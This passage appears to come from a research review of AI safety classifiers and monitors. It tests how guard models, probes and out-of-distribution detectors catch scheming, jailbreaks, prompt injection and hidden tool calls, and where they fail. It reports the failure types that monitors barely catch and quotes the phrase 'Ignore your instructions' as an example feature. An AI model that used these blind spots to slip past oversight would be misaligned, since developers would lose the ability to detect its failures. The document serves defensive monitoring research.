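The benefit for scheming appeared in all six models that Feng and colleagues tested. The benefit for hidden tool calls appeared in all three Gemma models, but in the two larger Qwen models the combined training did worse than the union. More variety sometimes reduced recall below that of the original guard model. On controlling responses, for example, recall fell from 72.0% to 68.6% in the smallest Gemma model and from 84.7% to 81.5% in the largest.

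Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on variety alone, and the mixed results support this. Still, models trained on all but one of the seven failure types caught an average of 51.8% of failures of the type left out, compared with 31.3% for the original guard model. Part of that increase comes from resemblance between types, but real training sets would sometimes benefit from it too.

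### Adding a detector of unfamiliar input

Feng and colleagues also combine the guard model with a detector that measures how much a conversation differs from the safe training data. They reason that a new kind of failure will at least look unusual.

Their first detector uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. They fine-tune a model to predict the safe training conversations word by word. For a conversation of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the standard formula is

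$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Because perplexity depends on an average over tokens, failures that span many tokens are easier to detect than short ones. Suppose an ordinary token adds 1 to the sum and a surprising token adds 4. A false claim of 10 tokens in a 500-token conversation raises the average from 1 to 1.06, while flattery that fills half of the conversation raises it to 2.5. When Feng and colleagues examined individual conversations, they found many surprising tokens in sycophantic answers but only a few in a lie about a tool call.

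The second detector uses the guard model's internal activations. Feng and colleagues take the vector $h$ from the last layer at the last token and calculate the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $C$ of these vectors over the safe training conversations. The Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation is

$$D = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top C^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

This is an ordinary distance adjusted for how much each direction normally varies. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 10 units gives a distance of 10 on the first and 1 on the second.

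The combined score is a weighted sum:

$$S_{\text{combined}} = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

Feng and colleagues choose the largest weight $\lambda$ that does not reduce recall on in-distribution harm at a 1% false positive rate. They do not use the held-out failures to choose it. When they use both detectors, they first put the two scores on a common scale and average them.

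The next table shows recall on the failures, and false alarms on 500 harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. The last row uses a third kind of detector, based on the instruction-tuned model's reported uncertainty about the conversation.

| Method (Gemma 2 9B) | Mean recall, seven held-out types (%) | Published mean, with in-distribution set (%) | Harmless Swahili flagged (%) |
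|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 31.3 | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| With perplexity | 36.3 | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 38.1 | 44.8 | 98.4 |
| With both | 39.2 | 45.7 | 97.8 |
| With the prompted model's uncertainty | 34.0 | 41.2 | 1.1 |

Using both detectors raised recall on jailbreaks from 46.3% to 70.0% and on scheming from 37.1% to 51.4%. Recall hardly changed on the three types that the guard model was missing. It fell from 2.8% to 2.2% on hidden tool calls and rose from zero to 0.6% on insecure code. The Mahalanobis detector alone caught 8.5% of hidden tool calls, but the prompted model caught more. The detectors mostly improved recall on failures that the guard model could already partly recognize.

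The published figures for these combinations are not entirely consistent. The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* gives the Mahalanobis combination an average of 46.7%, slightly ahead of the 46.5% for both detectors. Almost all of the difference from the paper comes from missing tools, where the Mahalanobis combination has a recall of 17.4% on the leaderboard and 2.7% in the paper. It is therefore unclear which of the two combinations is better. The benefit also depends on the permitted false positive rate. Adding both detectors raises the published average by about 2 points when that rate is 0.5% and by about 6 points when it is 2%.

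A detector that reacts to unfamiliar text also flags harmless text, and the Mahalanobis combination flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data, the false alarm rate fell to 7.6% and average recall stayed the same. They conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. That is reasonable for a language with many users, where developers would notice the problem quickly. But 7.6% is still far above the intended 1%, and developers would have to make a separate correction for each new kind of harmless conversation after it had already caused false alarms.

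Swahili is also the only unfamiliar harmless text in the benchmark. Unlike AutoMonitor-Bench, MOOD does not pair its failures with harmless counterparts, so some of the improvement on jailbreaks could come from flagging anything written in a cipher, including a harmless puzzle. The prompted model's uncertainty looks attractive because it flagged just 1.1% of the Swahili conversations, although it added only 2.7 points of recall to the guard model.

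*Position*, a critique of detectors that read unfamiliarity from a classifier's activations, raises a more general objection. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of the two, because training gives it no reason to represent the features that set airplanes apart. In MOOD, however, activations from the fine-tuned guard model worked better than those from the pretrained model, with published averages of 44.8% and 39.4%. Fine-tuning evidently left useful information in the activations, though very little of it helped with insecure code, where recall reached only 1.8%.

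### Larger models and ensembles

Guard models improved with size. In the Qwen2.5 family, average recall on the seven held-out types was 21.5% with 1.5 billion parameters, 24.0% with 7 billion and 28.5% with 32 billion. Adding both detectors to the smallest model raised its recall to 29.9%, slightly above that of the largest model alone, which is about 20 times its size. Feng and colleagues take this as a strong argument for detectors, but the comparison leaves out the detectors' false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text.

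Increasing model size did not help with the hardest failures. Guard models of every size in both families caught at most 3.1% of hidden tool calls, at most 0.9% of missing tools and no insecure code. The benefit of adding detectors did not grow steadily with size either. For the largest Gemma model (27 billion parameters), both detectors together raised the average over the held-out types by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for all sizes and suspect that these settings did not suit that model.

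Feng and colleagues also tried an ensemble, fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B five times and using the highest of the five models' scores. The idea is that models trained separately should agree on familiar conversations and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so a high score from any of them is a warning. The ensemble's average recall on the held-out types was 29.5%, compared with 31.3% for the single guard model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ensemble was about two points better than the single model.

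The five models' scores were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like one model. All five started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training data, so they probably had the same blind spots. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a similar problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Ensembles were more diverse and generalized better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even with separate pretraining, all the members often made the same mistake.

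## Transfer to nearby tasks and failure to follow new instructions

The guard models in MOOD classify every conversation as safe or unsafe. A classifier that takes its criterion from the prompt can apply many criteria, including ones it was never trained on. In May 2026, Martin and Roger trained models on one classification task and tested them on others. A model trained only to recognize requests for help with cyber attacks became much better at detecting AI agents that do dangerous things nobody asked for. But after similar training, a model kept applying its old criterion when the prompt gave a new one.

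### Single-token training

Each training example contains a written criterion, a transcript, and an instruction to reply with 1 if the transcript matches the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The loss covers only the one-token reply, and the score compares the probabilities of 1 and 0, as it does for the prompted baseline.

Martin and Roger used three Qwen3 models, with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 32 (the width of the thin matrices $B$ and $A$) on all attention and feed-forward layers, with a scaling factor α of 32 and no dropout. The learning rate started at $1 \times 10^{-4}$, and each batch held 64 examples. They drew on five datasets:

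| Dataset | Examples | What a positive label means |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 | The user wants help with an attack, fraud or similar |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 | The user wants help with chemical weapons |
| ControlArena | 4,000 | An AI agent takes a dangerous action nobody requested |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | The review is favorable |
| Covert Reasoning | 1,500 | A model secretly works on a math problem while answering a biology question |

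Language models wrote the cyber and chemical conversations, with instructions to avoid borderline cases. The cyber data differ from ControlArena in format as well as subject. In a cyber conversation, the wrongdoer is a user who sends one message and gets one reply, whereas in a ControlArena transcript it is an AI agent working through a coding task with many messages and tool calls.

### How much carries over

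Training on cyber harm alone recovered 75% of the improvement on ControlArena that came from training on ControlArena itself. In the notation used earlier, with every score measured on the ControlArena test set,

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{M(f_{\text{cyber}}) - M(f_0)}{M(f_{\text{target}}) - M(f_0)} = 0.75$$

The numerator is a transfer change and is clearly positive, but the share can make the remaining difference look small. Suppose the baseline's AUROC were 0.80 and training on the target task raised it to 0.96. The cyber-trained model would then reach 0.92. Given pairs of one harmful and one harmless example, it would rank 8% in the wrong order, twice the 4% for the model trained on the target task.

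Two details of the comparison affect how to read the 75%. ControlArena has four environments, and Martin and Roger trained on two and tested on the other two, so even the model trained on ControlArena was tested on unfamiliar environments. They also chose the learning rate that gave the best ControlArena test score after training on ControlArena. Choosing a setting on test data somewhat inflates scores, but here it mainly inflates the denominator, so 75% is more likely to be too low than too high. The choice of learning rate matters more when comparing training sets, because the best rate differed between data mixes.

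On ControlArena, training on the less similar data, chemical harm and film reviews, helped less than training on cyber harm. On Covert Reasoning, however, the model trained on film reviews did surprisingly well, even though a review's sentiment has nothing to do with hidden mathematics. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's very poor calibration. If a model is well calibrated, then 80% of the items it scores 0.8, for example, are positive. Martin and Roger plotted the scores before and after training and found that training made them more balanced and better separated.

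AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so better calibration alone can't explain a rise in it. But poor calibration lowers AUROC if the error varies between transcripts, perhaps with their length, or if many scores pile up at the same extreme value. Training on film reviews may have corrected one of these problems by giving the model practice in using both answers. The film reviews therefore serve as a control. If they improve results on a test of harmful behavior, some of the benefit of harm data on that test may also come from practice with the format.

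Data from nearby tasks also helped when some target data was available. Martin and Roger kept the ControlArena training set fixed and added more and more cyber examples, each with its own criterion in the prompt. The 8B model was still improving on ControlArena and Covert Reasoning when cyber examples outnumbered ControlArena examples 14 to 1, although they had thought that this much cyber data might turn it into little more than a cyber classifier.

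Inan and colleagues found a similar benefit with Llama Guard in 2023. They fine-tuned both Llama Guard and the general model they had built it from on ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the ToxicChat training data to match the general model trained on all of it. Before this training, the general model could not reliably produce the words "safe" and "unsafe", so Inan and colleagues set its score to zero. That zero is as poor a baseline as the zeros in MOOD, so the comparison after training is more informative.

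Single-token training also improved results on tasks in which the model writes more than one token. When the 8B model could reason before giving a score, training on cyber harm raised its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94. Martin and Roger also asked models to summarize transcripts in which an agent took a dangerous action. After cyber training, the summaries mentioned the action about as often as before but more often described it as suspicious. Because every transcript in this test contained a dangerous action, a model that had become more suspicious of everything would have produced the same result.

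Similar training transferred much less well in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Roger co-wrote. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on half of the types of lie to give a one-token verdict on whether a model had lied, then tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data but only reached 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than the prompted baseline. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did. For example, training on lies in which a model denied an ability helped to detect models that deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Training on a more varied mix of lies did not help either.

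Hopkins and colleagues suggest that other safety classifiers may have the same weakness. The cyber result shows that not all of them do, but in both studies transfer depends on what the training and test data have in common, and a shared label such as "lie" or "harm" is not enough.

### Overflowing and sticking

Martin and Roger describe two ways a fine-tuned model can follow its training data instead of its prompt, which they call overflowing and sticking. In overflowing, a model trained on cyber harm also flagged chemical harms and misinformation when asked whether a request was a cyber attack. For sticking, they gave a trained model the same kind of cyber conversations but asked, "Is the user French?" The model kept answering yes to the harmful ones. It had answered this question correctly before training, so sticking is a transfer loss in the strict sense defined earlier.

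Plain fine-tuning permits both failures because the training data do not penalize them. In the cyber dataset, the positive examples are attacks and fraud, and the negative examples are harmless requests about security, such as questions from students or professional testers. No example is a request about chemical weapons labeled 0, so a model that flags every harmful request gets the same loss as one that flags only cyber attacks. Sticking has a similar cause. If the criterion is identical in every training example, a model can reach a low loss without using it, and the loss does not depend on how the model would answer under a different criterion.

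The cyber criterion may also have encouraged overflowing. The version that Martin and Roger print includes the instruction to "block requests seeking to harm systems or people", which also covers a request for help with poisoning someone. If they used this wording to train the model in the overflowing test, there was some basis for it to learn a broad rule, but it still failed to switch to the narrower question.

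Training on several datasets doesn't necessarily make a model use the criterion in its prompt. In the 14-to-1 mixture, each dataset had its own criterion, but the model could also tell the datasets apart by their format. A model needs to use the criterion only when similar transcripts appear with different criteria and different correct answers. Inan and colleagues created such examples by removing the violated category from Llama Guard's list and changing the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorize them.

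Some common checks cannot detect sticking. Martin and Roger found that paraphrasing the criterion, or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0, did not change performance. This shows that the improvement does not depend on exact wording, but a model that ignored the criterion completely would also pass the paraphrase test. General benchmarks did not reveal the problem either. After training on 42,000 cyber examples, the 8B model scored 0.856 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 0.854 before training. Its score on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, was equally stable. Sticking occurs when the text resembles the training data, and IFEval's instructions don't come with cyber conversations. Martin and Roger think sticking did not harm the ControlArena results for the same reason, since those transcripts look quite different from the cyber data.

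A better test would ask a new question about familiar text, with answers unrelated to the old label. If the question is whether the user is French, both the harmful and the harmless conversations should include French and non-French users. If the model's answers match the harm labels instead of the users' nationality, it is still doing the old task.

### When overflowing looks like success

Whether overflowing counts as an error depends on the policy. In an invented example, a test set contains 100 cyber attacks, 100 chemical harms and 100 harmless requests. Two classifiers are instructed to flag only cyber attacks, and one of them overflows.

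| | Narrow classifier | Overflowing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Chemical harms flagged | 5 | 80 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 5 | 5 |
| Recall / false alarms if any harm counts | 47.5% / 5% | 85% / 5% |
| Recall / false alarms if only cyber counts | 90% / 5% | 90% / 42.5% |
| The same, with chemical harms left out of the test | 90% / 5% | 90% / 5% |

If the tester counts any harm as positive, the overflowing classifier seems to have generalized very well from cyber to chemical harm. Under the cyber-only policy, flagging chemical harms gives it a false alarm rate of 42.5%. If the test set has no chemical harms, the two classifiers look identical.

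Inan and colleagues used all three ways of scoring. They warned that the third can make results too optimistic, because leaving out the other categories removes difficult negatives. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, Llama Guard did well when any harm counted, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.847. This measure summarizes the share of flagged items that are truly harmful across levels of recall, and higher is better. Llama Guard scored lower when it had to identify each category separately, partly because it did not distinguish hate from violence in the way OpenAI's categories do. Replacing its original category list with OpenAI's raised the any-harm score only from 0.837 to 0.847. Such a small gain would be expected if the model relies mainly on a general notion of harm, though the overlap between the two lists could also help explain it.

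The 75% transfer to ControlArena may partly depend on the same tendency. ControlArena's negative examples are agents that faithfully did their job, so applying a broad rule about harm would not lower a model's score. MOOD also treats every kind of failure as unsafe, so overflowing would raise a guard model's recall there. Overflowing may suit an operator who wants to block everything harmful, but it would cause many false alarms for a company that runs a chemistry service and wants a separate cyber filter.

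### Similar failures in other models

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether guard models base their verdicts on the rules in the prompt. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the list, and counted how often the verdict changed to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply written policies, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Prompted Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, and in 82% when it could reason first. With no rules at all, the models nearly always answered "safe". DynaGuard therefore rarely flagged anything without a list of rules, but it often flagged a conversation when the list no longer included the rule that the conversation broke.

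Li and colleagues conclude that training on policies weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. Their comparison cannot establish this because they did not test the model DynaGuard was trained from. The 64% for Qwen3-4B may also overstate how well that model follows the rules. It flagged few violations even with all the rules present, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 26.9%. If the count includes conversations it had already called safe, some of the 64% reflects how rarely it flags anything, not a response to the deleted rule. Qwen3-4B with reasoning is a fairer comparison, though it had more time to think. Its F1 of 55.1% was close to DynaGuard's 56.6%, and it responded to the deleted rule more than twice as often.

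Following a new policy is difficult even for models with no classifier training, so when a fine-tuned classifier fails at it, fine-tuning may not be the cause. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can read a conversation and a policy and name every rule that the conversation violates. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, got the complete set right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when they had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. This scoring is strict because policies average about 20 rules. A model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 54% of the sets completely right.

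Before researchers studied whether safety classifiers stick to their training task, they had seen similar behavior in other fine-tuned models. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on classification scored almost zero on text generation. One proposed reason was that all the prompts began with the same symbols, so a model might respond to a new task as if it were its training task. With more distinctive prompts, a model trained to classify Amazon reviews produced usable summaries but still failed on another task, so the similar prompts were only part of the problem.

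### Classification first, instructions second

Martin and Roger largely corrected both overflowing and sticking by also training the model on general instructions, though this slightly reduced performance on the original classification task. The order of training mattered because of how training averages the loss.

In their experiment, 3,000 ControlArena examples contributed one token each to the loss. The 200,000 instruction examples had responses of about 4,000 tokens each, or 800 million tokens in total. If the two kinds of example are shuffled together, an average batch of 64 contains about one classification example. The batch loss is the mean over all the tokens that count:

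$$L_{\text{batch}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i, \qquad N \approx 1 + 63 \times 4{,}000 \approx 252{,}000$$

The one classification token receives a weight of about 1/252,000. In a batch of only classification examples, it would receive 1/64, roughly 4,000 times as much. The optimizer adjusts the overall size of each update, but the instruction tokens still determine nearly all of the update's direction.

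Martin and Roger did all the classification training before the instruction training, so that no batch mixed the two and the classification examples had their full weight. At all three model sizes, results on ControlArena were about as good as with classification training alone, even after 800 million instruction tokens. Shuffling the examples together lost much of the benefit. In a separate test on the 8B model, multiplying the classification loss by 125 also reduced the dilution of the classification examples.

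Their instruction data had an unusual feature that may explain part of this success. The original responses came from GPT models, and Martin and Roger replaced them with responses from the same Qwen3 model that they were about to train, so that the second stage would not teach it a new style. Training on a model's own earlier responses pulls it back toward its earlier behavior. If $p_0$ is the starting model and $p_\theta$ the current one, the expected loss on responses sampled from $p_0$ is

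$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}\left[\ln p_\theta(x)\right] = H(p_0) + \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p_0)$ does not change during training. The second term measures how far the current model has moved from the starting one, and is zero when they agree. The second stage therefore rewards the model for responding to ordinary prompts as it did before classification training, which includes paying attention to what they ask. It is less clear why this repairs sticking without undoing the improvement on ControlArena. The reason may be that ignoring a question conflicts with following the prompt, while detecting harm better does not. Responses from a different model might not work as well, since they would also pull the classifier toward that model's behavior.

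### What the error bars leave out

Martin and Roger calculate their 95% intervals with a bootstrap, which normally means drawing test examples at random, with replacement, and recalculating the score many times. The spread of these scores shows how much the result depends on the particular test examples. They compare shuffled and ordered training with a paired bootstrap, which uses the same examples for both models each time, and report $p < 0.001$. This is strong evidence that one trained model is better than the other, but it does not measure how much either model would change if they repeated the training with a different seed, which they do not report doing.

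The lack of repeated runs matters most when comparing model sizes. The 235B model kept much more of the benefit of early classification training through the instruction stage than the 8B model did, but Martin and Roger ran the larger model only once because more runs were too expensive. Larger models may retain more of the benefit, or that one run may have turned out unusually well.

Nearly all the experiments also use Qwen3. Martin and Roger ran a preliminary test on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that normally reasons before it answers. When they forced it to answer immediately, it performed near or below chance before training, and single-token training helped a lot. When it could reason first, the gains were small and inconsistent.

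## Holding out whole datasets and holding out topics

In Martin and Roger's experiments, a new task usually came from a new dataset, so the subject, format and labeling rules all changed at once. Researchers can partly separate these changes by choosing what to leave out of the training data. If they leave out a whole dataset, the classifier is tested on a new source, though it may have been trained on the same kind of harm from other datasets. If they leave out one topic within a dataset, it is tested on a new kind of harm, in examples that the same people collected and labeled in the same way. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a new source usually lowers accuracy more, but a new topic can lower it just as much when nothing left in the training data resembles it.

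### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that hijack an AI agent, often from inside an email or document it is reading. Fomin trained logistic regression probes on the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message, and did not fine-tune the model itself. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, though a fine-tuned model would learn from the same labels with the same loss.

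In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin shuffled all the prompts together, divided them into five parts, and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four. The AUROC was 0.996. Every test part, however, contained prompts from datasets that were also in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation tests each dataset $D_i$ with a probe trained on all the others:

$$\text{LODO}_i = M\big(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\, D_i\big)$$

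Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole collection and $M$ is the performance measure. Under this test, the AUROC fell to 0.912. It fell from 0.999 to 0.920 with Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 with Qwen-3.5-4B, and from 0.998 to 0.829 with Qwen-3.5-2B.

Both evaluations use the same prompts, so the drop cannot come from harder test data, which often inflates a generalization gap. But it does not show a transfer loss either. If $f_{\text{with}}$ is the classifier trained on everything and $f_{\text{without}}$ is the one that never saw dataset $D$, then

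$$M(f_{\text{with}}, D) - M(f_{\text{without}}, D) = \text{gain on } D - \text{transfer change on } D$$

The untrained model's score appears in both terms on the right and cancels out, so the drop can be large even when the transfer change is positive.

A dataset with only malicious prompts has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin had to pool the scores of all the probes (17, because one small dataset was merged into a similar one). The pooled AUROC can compare a malicious prompt scored by one probe with a harmless prompt scored by another. If a probe gives low scores to everything in its dataset, the pooled AUROC falls even if the probe orders the prompts correctly. This probably explains part of the drop, because the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Some probes also ordered prompts poorly. AUROC within the datasets that contain both classes ranged from 0.994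 down to 0.655.

Six datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training with accuracy when the whole dataset was held out. The two columns use different samples of each dataset.

| Dataset | Malicious (%) | Accuracy, familiar source (%) | Accuracy, dataset left out (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
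| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

Cross-validation doesn't show which datasets a classifier will do poorly on when they are held out, and neither do results from another model. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, the classifier detected 98.9% of the injections with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

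### How the source gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only harmless ones. This offers a probe an easy way to reduce its training loss:

1. Prompts from one source look alike. Enron consists of office emails, and every prompt in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, comes with the same system prompt.
2. If all prompts from a source have the same label, any feature that marks the source also predicts the label, so training gives that feature a large weight.
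3. In cross-validation, the test prompts come from the same sources, and the feature works there too.
4. On a new source, the feature is either absent or misleading.

Email formatting may be an example of a misleading feature. When the Enron dataset is held out, most of the emails left in training come from datasets of email attacks, so a probe can learn that email formatting is a sign of malice. False alarms on Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when it was held out.

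A classifier could score well on the ordinary test just by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. If it identified only the dataset and used that dataset's share of malicious prompts as its score, it would reach an accuracy of about 90% and an AUROC of about 0.97, by a rough calculation from the published sizes and shares. That AUROC is higher than the 0.912 that the real probes achieved on datasets they had not seen.

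The activations contain enough information to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained another logistic regression to do this, and it was right 89.1% of the time with the raw activations that the safety probe uses and 96.6% of the time with a decomposed form of them. Guessing among the 18 datasets would be right about 5.6% of the time.

Single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop, though. Accuracy fell most on Jayavibhav, where half of the prompts are malicious, so a classifier can't infer the label from the source. Across five datasets that contain a real mixture of classes, the average drop from cross-validation was 12.5 points. Attacks within one dataset may share phrasing that attacks elsewhere lack, or its labelers may have defined "malicious" differently.

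### Features that depend on one dataset

To find the features behind the gap, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Ideally, each number corresponds to one recognizable feature of the text, such as role-play. Fomin trained a classifier on these features and checked how much each coefficient depended on any single dataset. If $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ with all datasets in training and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its coefficient without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

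$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

An invented example with three datasets shows how it works.

| Feature | Coefficient, all datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email formatting | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| "Ignore your instructions" | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.80 |

The email feature gets nearly all of its weight from dataset C, whereas the feature for demands to ignore instructions predicts malice whichever dataset is held out. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients (28%) were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were in Gemma-3-27B. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 increases Llama's share from 14% to 56%.

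Low retention does not prove that a feature is spurious. Nearly all the password extraction attempts in the collection are in Mosscap, so a feature that responds to password requests would lose most of its weight without that dataset, even though such requests are attacks in that setting. Mosscap accounts for more of the shortcuts than any other dataset Fomin lists, and some of them may be useful knowledge that a classifier could learn from only one dataset.

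### Seven attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. The table shows how much each changed the overall leave-one-dataset-out result.

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Remove the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Penalize activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 |
| Weight examples by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
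| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

The penalty on revealing the dataset also gave unstable results across training seeds.

For the last remedy, Fomin found the 16 directions in activation space that best distinguish the datasets and deleted them before training the probe. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email injections, but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify a dataset therefore also carry information about attacks, so removing everything specific to the source also removes some of the evidence of harm. This is expected when a dataset contains only one kind of attack.

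Deleting the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

### Leaving out a whole category

When Fomin leaves out AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the similar HarmBench stays in training. Leave-one-category-out evaluation removes both from training, and it lowered the pooled AUROC by 2.8 points more than leaving out one dataset at a time did.

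| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out (%) | Accuracy, whole category left out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2 | 90.5 |

The probe's AUROC fell by 8.4 points from a familiar source to a new one, about three times the drop from a new category, but this comparison may understate the effect of category. The jailbreak category was never fully absent, because Qualifire and Jayavibhav also contain jailbreaks and stayed in training. The three injection datasets differ so much in format that training on one may have helped the probe little on the others. The two harmful-request datasets were the most alike within a category, and accuracy on them fell by 26.5 points when both were held out.

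### A prompted model as the baseline

Fomin also asked Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose activations the probe uses, to label each prompt as safe or unsafe. This is a prompted baseline as defined earlier, but it is compared here with a trained probe, and training a probe is a milder intervention than fine-tuning. The prompted model labeled 4.4% of harmless prompts unsafe, and Fomin set the probe's threshold to give the same false alarm rate.

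| Category | Prompted model, recall (%) | Probe, dataset left out, recall (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 85.8 | 67.0 | −18.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 60.0 | 62.7 | +2.7 |
| Password extraction | 31.8 | 63.4 | +31.6 |
| Indirect injection | 7.1 | 64.9 | +57.8 |
| Injection through tools | 21.5 | 94.5 | +73.0 |

The probe was far better than the prompted model at detecting injections but clearly worse on harmful requests. When the whole category of harmful requests was left out of training, the probe's recall at its default threshold was 44.6%, about 41 points below the prompted model's.

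The composition of the training data may explain this result. AdvBench and HarmBench together supply less than 2% of the malicious prompts, while three datasets of injections and password attacks supply about 70%, so the probe learned mainly to recognize hijacking attempts. Llama-3.1-8B had already been trained to refuse harmful requests, and asking it a simple question about safety draws on that training. The training helps less when an email hides an instruction to an agent and the user's own request is harmless.

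The large gains depend on the prompt. Fomin tested four prompts on about 10,000 injections and harmless texts, and recall on injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that reached 93% raised false alarms on 18.9% of harmless texts. A prompt with three worked examples detected 46.0% of injections with 3.5% false alarms, and the probe detected 68.2% at about the same false alarm rate. With this prompt, the probe's advantage on indirect injection shrinks from 58 points to 22.

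### A change of length and language

A new source can differ from the training data in ways unrelated to the kind of harm. One example is a safety task in the 2026 edition of PAN, a yearly series of text analysis competitions. According to the *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), each item contains a user's question, a model's written reasoning and its final answer, and participants decide whether the reasoning is safe. The questions are openly harmful requests, disguised ones, and harmless ones that contain alarming words.

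Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, for this task. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the official test. The training items averaged 40 to 56 reasoning steps in a single language, while the test items averaged about five steps in more than 15 languages. On the test, the fine-tuned model may have done no better than a classifier that always gives the more common answer, which would have a macro-F1 between 0.33 and 0.5, depending on the balance of the classes.

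Condrey concludes that validation selects the features least likely to transfer. He also writes that the model with the best validation score did worst on the test, but the paper's results contradict this. Between validation and the test, a word-frequency model fell from 0.793 to 0.500, a decision-tree model from 0.502 to 0.362, and a rule that looked for refusals from 0.624 to 0.350. XLM-RoBERTa was second best of these four systems on the test. Validation scores were much higher than test scores for every system, but the two systems that did best in validation also did best on the test.

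Systems built on prompted models did better. Five language models voting together scored 0.551. Condrey's final system, which combined several prompts with a search for refusals in 22 languages, scored 0.660 and came third of seven teams. These models differ from XLM-RoBERTa and are much larger, so the comparison is useful for choosing which system to deploy but doesn't show whether fine-tuning did damage.

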